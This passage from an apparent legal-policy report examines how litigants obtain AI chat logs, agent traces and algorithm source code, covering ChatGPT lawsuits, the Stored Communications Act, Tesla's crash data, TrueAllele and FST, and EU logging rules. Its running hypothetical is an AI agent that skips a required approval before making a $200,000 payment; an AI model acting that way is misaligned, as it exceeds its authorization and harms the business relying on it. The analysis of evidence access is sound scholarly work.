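Soelberg's own estate filed a second lawsuit, in federal court, on December 29, 2025. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue alongside the state case because the state case concerns Adams's death and the federal case concerns her son's suicide. Neither case appears to have produced a public order on the logs. If Soelberg deleted any chats that summer, they may have survived anyway, because the preservation order in the publishers' copyright case should have stopped OpenAI from erasing them.

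In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a court acted much faster. A woman suing under a pseudonym said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. Her lawyers at Edelson PC also represent the Raines and Adams's estate. Their application, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), says OpenAI banned the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld the ban on appeal, and restored the account the next day. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and in April a court ordered his release on procedural grounds.

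Doe knew about the ban only because the man had copied her on his emails to OpenAI. Her lawyers had the titles of two of his chats and presented one, "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign of violent plans. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the title more likely referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy. Someone would have to read the chat itself to tell which interpretation is right.

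OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but not to hand over the logs. On April 13, four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe had also asked for internal messages about the ban and its reversal, which matter at least as much to a negligence claim as the chat logs, but the order, as reported, covers only the logs.

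The man was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear from him. Volokh saw this as a free-speech problem with locking the man's account. It is also a privacy problem with disclosing his chats, though giving them only to Doe's lawyers seems a reasonable compromise given the threats.

The fourth case concerns the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which left eight victims dead and 27 people injured. OpenAI had removed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025, but a second stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government sued in California. The public first read about the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in a September article in Mother Jones, which did not describe its sources, as the Winnipeg Free Press's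 *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reason for secrecy and set the unsealing for December 8. Tactical advice, guidance on making weapons and some identifying details will stay hidden, as the plaintiffs had asked. Whether the public may see the logs is a separate question from whether the plaintiffs may have them, because the public has a much stronger claim to see court filings than material exchanged in discovery. If the unsealing goes ahead, people outside the case will be able to read what ChatGPT wrote instead of relying on a complaint or a leak.

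British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena over a shooting at Florida State University.

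### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Stored Communications Act could be a serious obstacle in these cases, because the plaintiffs want the words of an identified person. The Act restricts disclosure by public providers of electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for them. Its exceptions include consent and warrants, but not civil discovery.

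In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a California federal court held that the Stored Communications Act protected private messages on Facebook and MySpace from a civil subpoena. The restriction can apply even when the provider is the defendant. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), the judge refused to order YouTube to hand over users' private videos.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that a chatbot company may well provide both kinds of service because it both transmits and stores prompts and answers. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) adds that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have counted search queries as contents. She also cites a warrant for ChatGPT records that a federal agent sought under the Act, but acknowledges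 that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants.

However, a person using ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system, not through OpenAI to somebody else. In the *JetBlue* privacy case of 2005, a New York federal judge held that an airline did not become a communication service by running a website that customers wrote to. If OpenAI is the recipient of the prompts, it could arguably give the necessary consent itself.

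The protection for stored data also requires that the company not be authorized to access the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, but it doesn't train on business data by default. A court that read the requirement literally might therefore protect a company's API traffic better than a teenager's conversations.

In mid-2026 Colorado Lawyer identified no reported decision that directly addressed the question. In December Corley rejected OpenAI's claim that the Act applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's accounts. That ruling is the most direct answer so far, but it came from one trial judge in a dispute about sealing, and other judges don't have to follow it. Kahn's order in the *Doe* case is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Act, since the man had not consented. But the public accounts of that hearing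 don't mention the Act, so Kahn may not have considered it.

If the Act does apply, it could favor the company that holds the logs. One exception lets a provider make disclosures needed to protect its rights or property. A developer might use that exception to quote the logs in its defense while citing the Act to withhold them from a plaintiff.

The government can get these records more easily than a private plaintiff can, because only the government can get a warrant. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI gives user content to American law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

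### Users, heirs and strangers

Chat records are easiest to get when the user is still alive. ChatGPT lets account holders download their conversations, and OpenAI's terms say that users keep ownership of what they submit. The GDPR also gives people in Europe a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and Californians have a similar right. A formal request may produce more than the download does, because a safety score linked to an account is arguably personal data too. But neither method recovers a chat that the company has already erased.

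A litigant can seek an opponent's records through the opponent's own access to the account. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court held that the Stored Communications Act barred a pager company from answering a civil subpoena for the city's messages, but that the city had to agree to their release. The same approach should work for chats if the user is a party to the case. Subpoenaing the company directly is riskier. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a business dispute in which Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for a former executive's chats, including some used to prepare court papers. The judge blocked the subpoena, treating the records as legal work product, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal.

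An heir's access to a dead person's chats depends heavily on whether someone can unlock the phone. Matthew and Maria Raine could read their son Adam's chats without asking OpenAI. An heir without the phone may have to persuade the company or a court to release the chats. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines sue "as successors-in-interest" to Adam, which lets them bring his claims as well as their own.

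In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Stored Communications Act does not stop an email provider from giving a dead person's messages to the estate's representatives, who can consent on that person's behalf. The decision permitted disclosure but did not order it. Most states have adopted a version of a model law on digital assets. Under that law, a choice the user made through the company's online tool comes first, then the user's will, then the company's terms of service. According to veda.ng, a personal website, ChatGPT has no such tool, and an ordinary clause in a will about reading someone's email would not by itself give access to their chats.

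If the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, heirs may find it easier to get the logs. The model law requires the user's consent or a court's direction before a company discloses the contents of protected communications, but it generally lets an executor obtain other digital assets unless the user objected. European heirs can't rely on the GDPR because it does not protect the data of the dead, but individual countries may have their own rules.

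People who don't hold the account are in the weakest position to get its chats. Adams had no account to export and could not have consented to the release of her son's chats. Her estate might get them through his estate, which could consent or obtain them in its own lawsuit, but the two estates have separate lawyers and may have different interests. A European in Doe's position could ask for personal data about herself in someone else's chats, but the company could refuse to the extent that disclosure would harm the other person's rights. In the United States she would probably have to sue, as Doe did.

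### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They were standing beside the SUV and, like Adams, were not using the product.

Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded their crash data to Tesla, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Electrek (2025), a news site about electric cars, reports that Tesla had this car's data on its servers within minutes. When the police asked for it, Tesla directed them to other data. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol had removed the computer parts from the car and tried to get the data from them. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla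 Autopilot Crash Trial*, Riso testified that a Tesla technician told him the file was corrupted. He called the technician's sworn statement about the retrieval "untrue", and said he would have used the data in his report and contacted the federal agencies that were asking about the crash.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and when their lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it did not exist. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the control units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching them on to see what was left. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly who specializes in damaged Teslas, strongly advised against it. Deleting a file usually marks its space as free without wiping it, so starting the computer can write new data over what remains.

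The court instead let an outside expert make a bit-for-bit copy of the memory. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), greentheonly opened the copy on a laptop and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the data. Without that confirmation, Tesla could have argued that the upload had failed. According to Electrek, the company did not admit that the data existed until it saw this evidence. Tesla acknowledged handling the matter clumsily but denied hiding the data on purpose.

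Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages (Fortune, 2025). At trial, the plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot stayed on and gave no urgent warning, even though the car's map marked the road as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla blamed the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator. The data helped both sides because it also recorded the driver's actions.

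On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Nobody knows how much the missing data contributed to the punitive award. Because the data turned up, it wasn't "lost" under Rule 37(e), but the jurors still heard about the search for it.

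The public might never have heard about it if the case had settled. According to The Spokesman-Review, Angulo and Benavides's sister said they turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know how Tesla had deceived them. Tesla said it would appeal, but first asked Bloom for a new trial, arguing partly that evidence about the missing data had unfairly prejudiced the jury. She refused in February 2026.

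### Whether a cloud model leaves a second copy

The plaintiffs recovered the data because the car's computer was in a police storeroom rather than at Tesla, so an expert could copy all of it without Tesla's cooperation. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman says that a memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day the car was bought, and that extracting it is painful but possible.

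A ChatGPT user has nothing comparable. Their phone or browser may keep some of the text, and screenshots or an earlier download may keep more, but the full record is on the developer's servers. A judge is unlikely to let a plaintiff's expert copy those servers, because that would expose the data of millions of other people. Deleted data is also much harder to recover from the servers, because cloud systems typically spread encrypted data across many disks and reuse the space.

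A business using an API is in a better position. The developer's replies include identifiers, and if the wholesaler's software saved them, the wholesaler can prove that the developer processed a particular request at a particular time. These identifiers resemble the upload confirmation in the Tesla case, but they don't prove that the developer kept the log. The wholesaler's server may also hold the agent's tool calls and their results, though any reasoning text on it may be encrypted. If the model ran on the wholesaler's hardware, as an open-weight model can, that hardware would be closely comparable to the car in the Tesla case.

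None of these copies includes the developer's safety scores or its staff's decisions. Doe, for example, could learn from a copied email that OpenAI had restored the account, but not why. For the payment, the wholesaler's server is the closest equivalent to the car's computer, and somebody should copy its disk before anyone restarts or updates the agent.

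## Access to algorithms in earlier cases

Long before ChatGPT, people challenging automated decisions had to persuade judges to order access to evidence they had no copy of. They usually wanted source code (the human-readable instructions that make up a program) or the formula behind a score, rather than logs. Few courts have ruled on access to AI logs, so lawyers on both sides will probably argue from these older cases.

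### TrueAllele in California and New Jersey

TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, analyzes DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect, rather than an unrelated person, had contributed to the sample. The company treats the source code as a trade secret.

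In 2012, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. One laboratory estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share the DNA profile it had matched to Chubbs. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer wanted TrueAllele's code to question Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics, about the large difference between the two figures. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused to provide it.

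The California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*. California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The court held that a defendant must first show specifically that the secret is relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's DNA expert had sworn that nobody could properly check the result without the code, but had not explained how the code would help or what it might reveal. The defense also had TrueAllele's manuals, patents and published articles, and Cybergenetics had offered to run the program on some of the defense's own data. The trial judge had relied on Chubbs's constitutional right to confront witnesses, but the appeal court held that this right did not extend to pretrial disclosure of privileged material. Justia's *California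 v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) summarizes a later appeal with the same result for a rival program, STRmix.

Cybergenetics (2022) has since published the results of running nine methods on the Chubbs data. The ratios ranged from about 10,000 to 1.6 quintillion, with TrueAllele's the highest. Two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of about 1,700. All nine results implicated Chubbs, who pleaded no contest in 2016, so the choice of program may not have mattered much to the outcome, though it could in a closer case.

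The New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The police said Pickett and another man had fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett's DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. Before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence, the defense asked for its source code, bug reports and records of changes. The judge refused, but the Appellate Division reversed that decision.

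The New Jersey court also required a specific showing of need. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific the request is; whether a protective order can safeguard the company's secrets; and any other factors particular to the case. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. His 24-page declaration explained what a review would involve and why it required running the code as well as reading it. The two courts applied fairly similar tests, and much of the difference in outcome came from what the experts had written.

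They also disagreed about how much to trust the company's own evidence. Prosecutors in New Jersey relied on 36 validation studies, which compare a program's answers with known or expected ones. Cybergenetics, law enforcement laboratories or both carried out the studies, and Perlin was an author of six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. According to Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief, all the studies predated the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case. The court added that a breathalyzer can be checked against a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with.

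The court also found the company's terms of inspection too restrictive. An expert could read the code on a supervised computer and take handwritten notes, but would automatically owe $1 million for any breach and would need $3 million in insurance. Perlin had estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He argued that the code would therefore be useless to the defense, but his estimate was also a good argument that only letting an expert read the code did not provide real access.

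### What the FST code revealed

Pickett's lawyers could cite the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's office to give the program's code to the defense in one case, and the news organization ProPublica later won the code's public release.

Adams found a function in FST that appeared in none of the published descriptions. A DNA test examines which variants a person carries at several locations on the genome. If the frequencies of the variants at a location added up to more than 0.97, FST dropped that location from the calculation without notifying the user.

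A sample's overall likelihood ratio is roughly the product of the ratios at each location. Suppose four locations each favor the prosecution by 10 to 1 and a fifth favors the defense by 10 to 1. The overall ratio is 10⁴ × 0.1, or 1,000. If the program drops the fifth location, the ratio rises to 10,000. Dropping a location that favors the prosecution would lower the ratio, but the court accepted that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. FST had passed several validation studies, which hadn't exposed the problem. The medical examiner stopped using the program.

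The court's other main example, STRmix, is weaker. In the opinion's introduction, the court credits a forced review of the source code with finding errors in the program, but it later accepts that ordinary testing had found them first. The developer, STRmix (2021), replied that laboratory analysts had found the error and that its effects were minor. In a January 2025 brief in another case, the State of New Jersey accused a defense expert of misleading the court in *Pickett* about STRmix. The court's reasoning in *Pickett* holds without STRmix, because the FST function alone shows that a code review can catch what validation studies miss.

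### Twenty-one refusals out of 24

Cen and colleagues examined 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code. Judges refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. Under the *Frye* standard, which requires general acceptance among scientists, judges refused 12 times and ordered disclosure once. Under the *Daubert* standard, which explicitly includes testability as a factor, they refused three times and ordered disclosure once. The other refusals came from Georgia and Virginia, which have their own standards.

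Many of the judges who refused disclosure cited a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, which had relied on two studies that Perlin had co-written. The 21 refusals are therefore not independent judgments that the code was unnecessary. The New Jersey Appellate Division called the resulting line of decisions a "house of cards". The three orders to disclose were all fairly recent, and in each case the defense could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

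Some judges held that questioning the developer was an adequate substitute for examining the code. New York's highest court took this view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), partly because an analyst chooses TrueAllele's settings and reviews its results. A concurring judge quoted testimony from the developer, Perlin, that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't."

### Secret scores in government decisions

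When a government relies on a secret program, the person affected can invoke due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a person will reoffend. It rated him high risk on all three scales. Loomis argued that due process required disclosure of how the program weighed its inputs and whom it compared him with.

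In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Loomis could check the 21 inputs drawn from his criminal history, dispute the scores and read the company's public guide. Studies in other states had also found the program reasonably accurate. The court required future reports to warn that the company kept its weighting secret and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. Such a warning can make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help anyone check whether Loomis's score was wrong.

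The Houston school district used EVAAS, a program that rated teachers by their students' test scores, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), the union's expert got some of the code under a protective order but still couldn't reproduce a single score, because each score depended on the data of teachers and students across the district and the state. The district argued that a general description of the method was enough, but the judge held that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge did not order the vendor to disclose its trade secrets, reasoning that the proper remedy was to stop dismissals based on unverifiable scores. The district later agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on such scores.

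This approach protects the trade secret and the teachers' jobs, but no one learns how accurate the scores were. It also works only against an organization that can stop using the program. A promise not to use the agent again would not recover the $200,000 the wholesaler has already lost.

For nearly two years, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud with no human involved. The state's auditor reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions and found no fraud in 93% of them, a rate that no claimant could have calculated from one file. In a lawsuit against the program's contractors, the agency objected to the cost of producing claimants' records. It had proposed to open them screen by screen, print each page and scan it. The contractors' lawyers pointed out that one database query might retrieve the records. According to Cen and colleagues, the court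 ruled that a party can't use its superior knowledge of its own data to obstruct discovery.

In Canada, records from a visa-processing tool no longer existed by the time anyone could request them. Immigration officers used the tool, Chinook, which is built on Microsoft Excel, to view many visa applications at once and choose from standard reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants who had been refused a study permit and visa argued that Chinook had limited the officer's independent judgment. They requested the spreadsheets, the officer's working notes and the output of a separate program that generates risk indicators.

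The court refused all three requests. It accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way to organize information already in the main case system, so it considered the spreadsheets unnecessary. It considered the notes marginally relevant at most, and found that the applicants had never received a risk score. Every day, the department deleted everything Chinook generated. The judge wrote that this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to change it.

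Once the daily deletion had removed the spreadsheets, nobody could check whether the government's description of them was right. The main system might show what information the officer could have consulted, but not what was on the screen. An AI agent raises the same problem, because a company might keep the customer's original email but not the shortened version that the model received.

### Lokken and Mobley

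Private companies also argue that a person made the decision. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and families say the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut short elderly patients' care after they left the hospital, although it had promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the predictions and aimed to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length.

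The plaintiffs sought documents about how the program works and why the company built it, as well as the underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025 because the plan could have meant litigating much of the case twice, and the company had resisted discovery from the start. The plaintiffs have won access to the design documents but not to the data, rules, source code or guidelines. According to Cen and colleagues, the case was still continuing in early 2026 on claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and acted in bad faith.

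The plaintiffs say that about 90% of the denials were wrong, a figure based on successful appeals. They also say that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials may be far below 90%. Records of every prediction and the staff's subsequent decision would allow a much better estimate. They would also show how often staff overruled the program, which is the best test of the company's claim that people made the decisions.

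In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. The judge let the case proceed in 2024, partly because one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, which suggested no person had read the application. Mobley's own records were therefore enough for the case to reach discovery. In May 2025, the judge conditionally certified a collective action on the age claim.

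Mobley then asked for the data Workday had used to check its software for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The plaintiffs cited a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool statistically for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Workday has withheld its internal audits as legally privileged, and the judge asked for more argument on the privilege claim. The company did agree to produce some of the software's training data, which may show what the program learned from but not which applicants it rejected.

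The most useful records would show who applied, what scores they received and who advanced. Workday said these records belonged to the employers that used its software, and the employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, which has them on its servers. As of early 2026 the case was still in discovery, and the court was due to rule later that year on whether the other claims could proceed as a class action. The wholesaler could face the same problem if it wanted other companies' traces, since a developer could say that they belong to its business customers.

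### The European right of access

Europeans can avoid some of these difficulties. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. They don't have to sue first or show that the information would help prove a claim.

Drivers, most of them British, used this right against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which handled their data through Dutch subsidiaries. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know why. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favor. Uber said its staff reviewed decisions to deactivate accounts, but in some cases the court was not convinced that the review was more than a formality. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions in those cases, and Ola to explain how it used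 fraud scores and earnings profiles to assign rides. It rejected the trade-secret objections because the companies had not justified keeping the drivers uninformed. That October a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then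 weighs both sides' interests. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case.

A language model's decision would be hard to explain in this way. A credit agency can change one number and recalculate the score, but a language model may give different answers to the same input, so the company would have to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears. The right also belongs to individuals and covers only their own data, so the wholesaler, as a company, can't use it, and a driver can't use it to see how Uber treated everyone else. The company also writes the explanation, and a driver can't easily check it against the records.

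### The privatization of proof

In most of the American cases, the person seeking access had to show what the material would reveal without having seen it. Cen and colleagues call this the privatization of proof. A private company controls the evidence and demands a justification for access, but it also holds the facts needed to provide one. If the judge accepts the demand, the requesting party needs access in order to justify getting access.

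The TrueAllele cases show one way to get specific grounds for access before seeing the code. Chubbs's expert had only general reasons to suspect the code. By the time of *Pickett*, a judge had ordered disclosure of the code of FST, a similar program, and defense lawyers had a concrete example of the kind of error they were looking for. Access in one case justified access in another, at least in New Jersey. Mobley had a different kind of evidence, the time stamp on a rejection email. Neither route is dependable, because the first requires a similar product whose code has already been disclosed and the second requires a telling detail in one's own records.

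A requesting party may not know what to ask for. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors are suing over the books Meta used to train its Llama models. Meta's designated witness testified that the company had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded. Download logs from a former employee turned up in April 2025. The authors learned about two internal databases, neither of which Meta had searched, only because a document Meta had produced linked to them.

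Judges can't simply grant every request, because some people sue in the hope that disclosure will give them grounds. But someone outside a frontier developer usually can't name the table that holds the agent traces, let alone say what is in it. If judges require that much detail at the start, the developer will rarely have to disclose anything.

### A three-part test, applied to agent traces

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use within the existing rules on relevance and proportionality. A judge would first compare how much each side has of the seven resources that AI companies tend to control, such as logs and computing power. The judge would deny the request if the requesting party can already prove its claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

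The judge would then define a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim, and ask whether

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

The benefit is what it would cost the requesting party to get equivalent access by other means. The risk is what the company might lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is. A request for the baseline itself always passes because the two sides of the inequality are equal, so every party whose claim gets this far receives some access.

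Finally, the company may offer an alternative if it is equally useful for proving the point and its ratio of benefit to risk is no lower. A company that cares about secrecy above all else could accept an adverse inference instead.

Suppose the developer says that its agent skips approval less than once in 10,000 runs, and the wholesaler asks for the traces of 30,000 runs by other customers to test this. The developer could test the claim with its own records but the wholesaler can't, so the request passes the first stage. Suppose the judge then chooses access to the same model version as the baseline, so that an expert can repeat the payment task. All the figures below are invented. Equivalent runs would cost the wholesaler $10 each, and a leak of the traces would cost the developer $5 million.

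| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the same model version | $20,000 | $5,000 | 4 |
| 30,000 traces, 2% chance of a leak | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 traces, 1% chance of a leak | $300,000 | $50,000 | 6 |

The request passes only if the chance of a leak is below 1.5%, and nobody can measure the chance of a leak from a law firm precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. The developer also supplies most of the information about its own potential losses. If a judge applied the inequality literally, the result would depend on which estimate the judge chose.

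The parties could dispute the baseline just as easily. The developer could argue that the minimum is the trace of the wholesaler's own run, since the claim concerns one payment. Suppose that trace is also worth $20,000 but would put only $100 at risk. The baseline ratio becomes 200, and the 30,000 traces pass only if their risk is $1,500 or less. The safer the minimum access is, the harder it is to get more, so the wholesaler would have a strange incentive to argue that the minimum is dangerous.

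Comparing ratios can also favor a small request over a much more valuable one. At a 2% chance of a leak, the benefit of the traces exceeds the risk by $200,000, compared with $15,000 for the baseline, yet the traces fail the ratio test. Subtracting risk from benefit isn't clearly right either, because one side gets the benefit while the other bears the risk. But the example suggests that a judge should consider the size of the stakes as well as the ratio.

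The test fits logs less well than code in three other ways. First, it measures the benefit of disclosure by the cost of getting equivalent access, but money can't recreate the trace of a past run that only the developer recorded. Second, it considers only the risk to the producing party, so harm to the customers whose traces are in the sample counts only if it would also harm the developer. Third, if the developer has already deleted the traces, the wholesaler couldn't prove its claim even with the developer's access, so the request fails at the first stage. The wholesaler would have to rely on the rules about lost evidence instead.

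The test is more useful as a set of questions. A judge who uses it must settle what the requesting party is trying to prove before anyone argues about secrecy, and a company that refuses one kind of access must propose another. In the wholesaler's case, the developer might offer to have a neutral expert count skipped approvals in the 30,000 traces and report only the total. If the expert could choose the sample and check that it was complete, the total would show how often approvals were skipped while exposing far less of the other customers' business.

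### From source code to logs

*Pickett*'s most useful lesson for disputes over logs is that a description of how software should work is not evidence that it worked that way. Like the TrueAllele validation studies, a developer's published safety evaluation may be accurate but cover an earlier version or different tasks. British courts convicted Post Office staff based on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system whose faults the defendants could not examine. A log of what an agent did avoids part of this problem if it records which version of the agent was running.

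The terms of access matter as much for logs as for code. An expert who may only read traces on a screen and copy them by hand can't count how often something occurs across 30,000 of them. The expert needs to run searches, save the results and discuss them with colleagues, under a protective order that bars any other use.

The trade-secret objection is weaker for ordinary logs than for source code. A competitor could learn little about how to build the model from a list of the payments an agent made. Hidden system prompts and the model's full reasoning text are more sensitive because a competitor could learn from them, but a developer can usually produce the tool calls without them. Privacy becomes the main objection, because chat logs, unlike TrueAllele's source code, contain many people's medical questions.

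Source code also remains available during a long dispute. Pickett's lawyers were arguing about access in 2019, and the code could still be inspected when they won their appeal in 2021. Few model logs would last that long without a demand to preserve them, and a party may have to make that demand before it can explain exactly what the logs will show.

Reading the code of a frontier model would reveal less than reading FST's did. Adams found a rule that a programmer had written, with the number 0.97 in it. A language model's behavior comes mostly from billions of learned weights, and nobody can read through them to find what makes an agent skip approval, so investigators have to rely more on logs and experiments. Their job is easier than Adams's in one respect, because they can check whether an agent asked before paying, while a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against.

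The constitutional arguments in these cases mostly don't apply to the wholesaler's. Loomis, Pickett and the Houston teachers faced a government, which owes people due process. Because a private developer has no such duty to its customers, the wholesaler can rely only on the ordinary rules of discovery and its contract. It can still use Adams's declaration as a model. The wholesaler's expert should name the fields needed from each trace, explain how they would show a skipped approval, and say why the developer's own summary could not show it.

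## Laws that require logging and disclosure

Discovery rules don't normally require a developer to create logs, so a litigant can request only those that already exist. A statute can require developers to keep logs before anything goes wrong. It can also let a regulator demand records without suing, or help a plaintiff whose opponent withholds them.

As of December 2026, none of the laws in the table requires the developer of a general-purpose chatbot or agent to routinely keep its output logs. "High-risk" is the EU's term for AI with certain sensitive uses, such as deciding whom to hire. A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the developers of such models.

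| Law and status | Must a log exist? | For how long? | Who may see it? | What can follow refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | At least six months | Regulators | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: in force | No, only technical documents and incident records | No period for chats | The Commission and its experts | The same fine |
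| EU AI Act, chatbots and agents from the model's own developer: in force | Only if the AI Office orders the company to keep its data | The Act sets no period | The AI Office and its experts | The same fine, plus daily penalties for some refusals |
| EU Product Liability Directive: products new to the market from December 9, 2026 | No | No period | The injured person, through a court | The court presumes that the product was defective |
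| California's SB 53: in force | No, only a short incident report | Five years for text cut from published documents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: starts January 1, 2027 | No, only an incident report | No period for chats | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal Trade Commission demand: in force | No | Relevant records, while the investigation lasts | The agency | A court order, then penalties for contempt |

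### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules start on different dates. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use.

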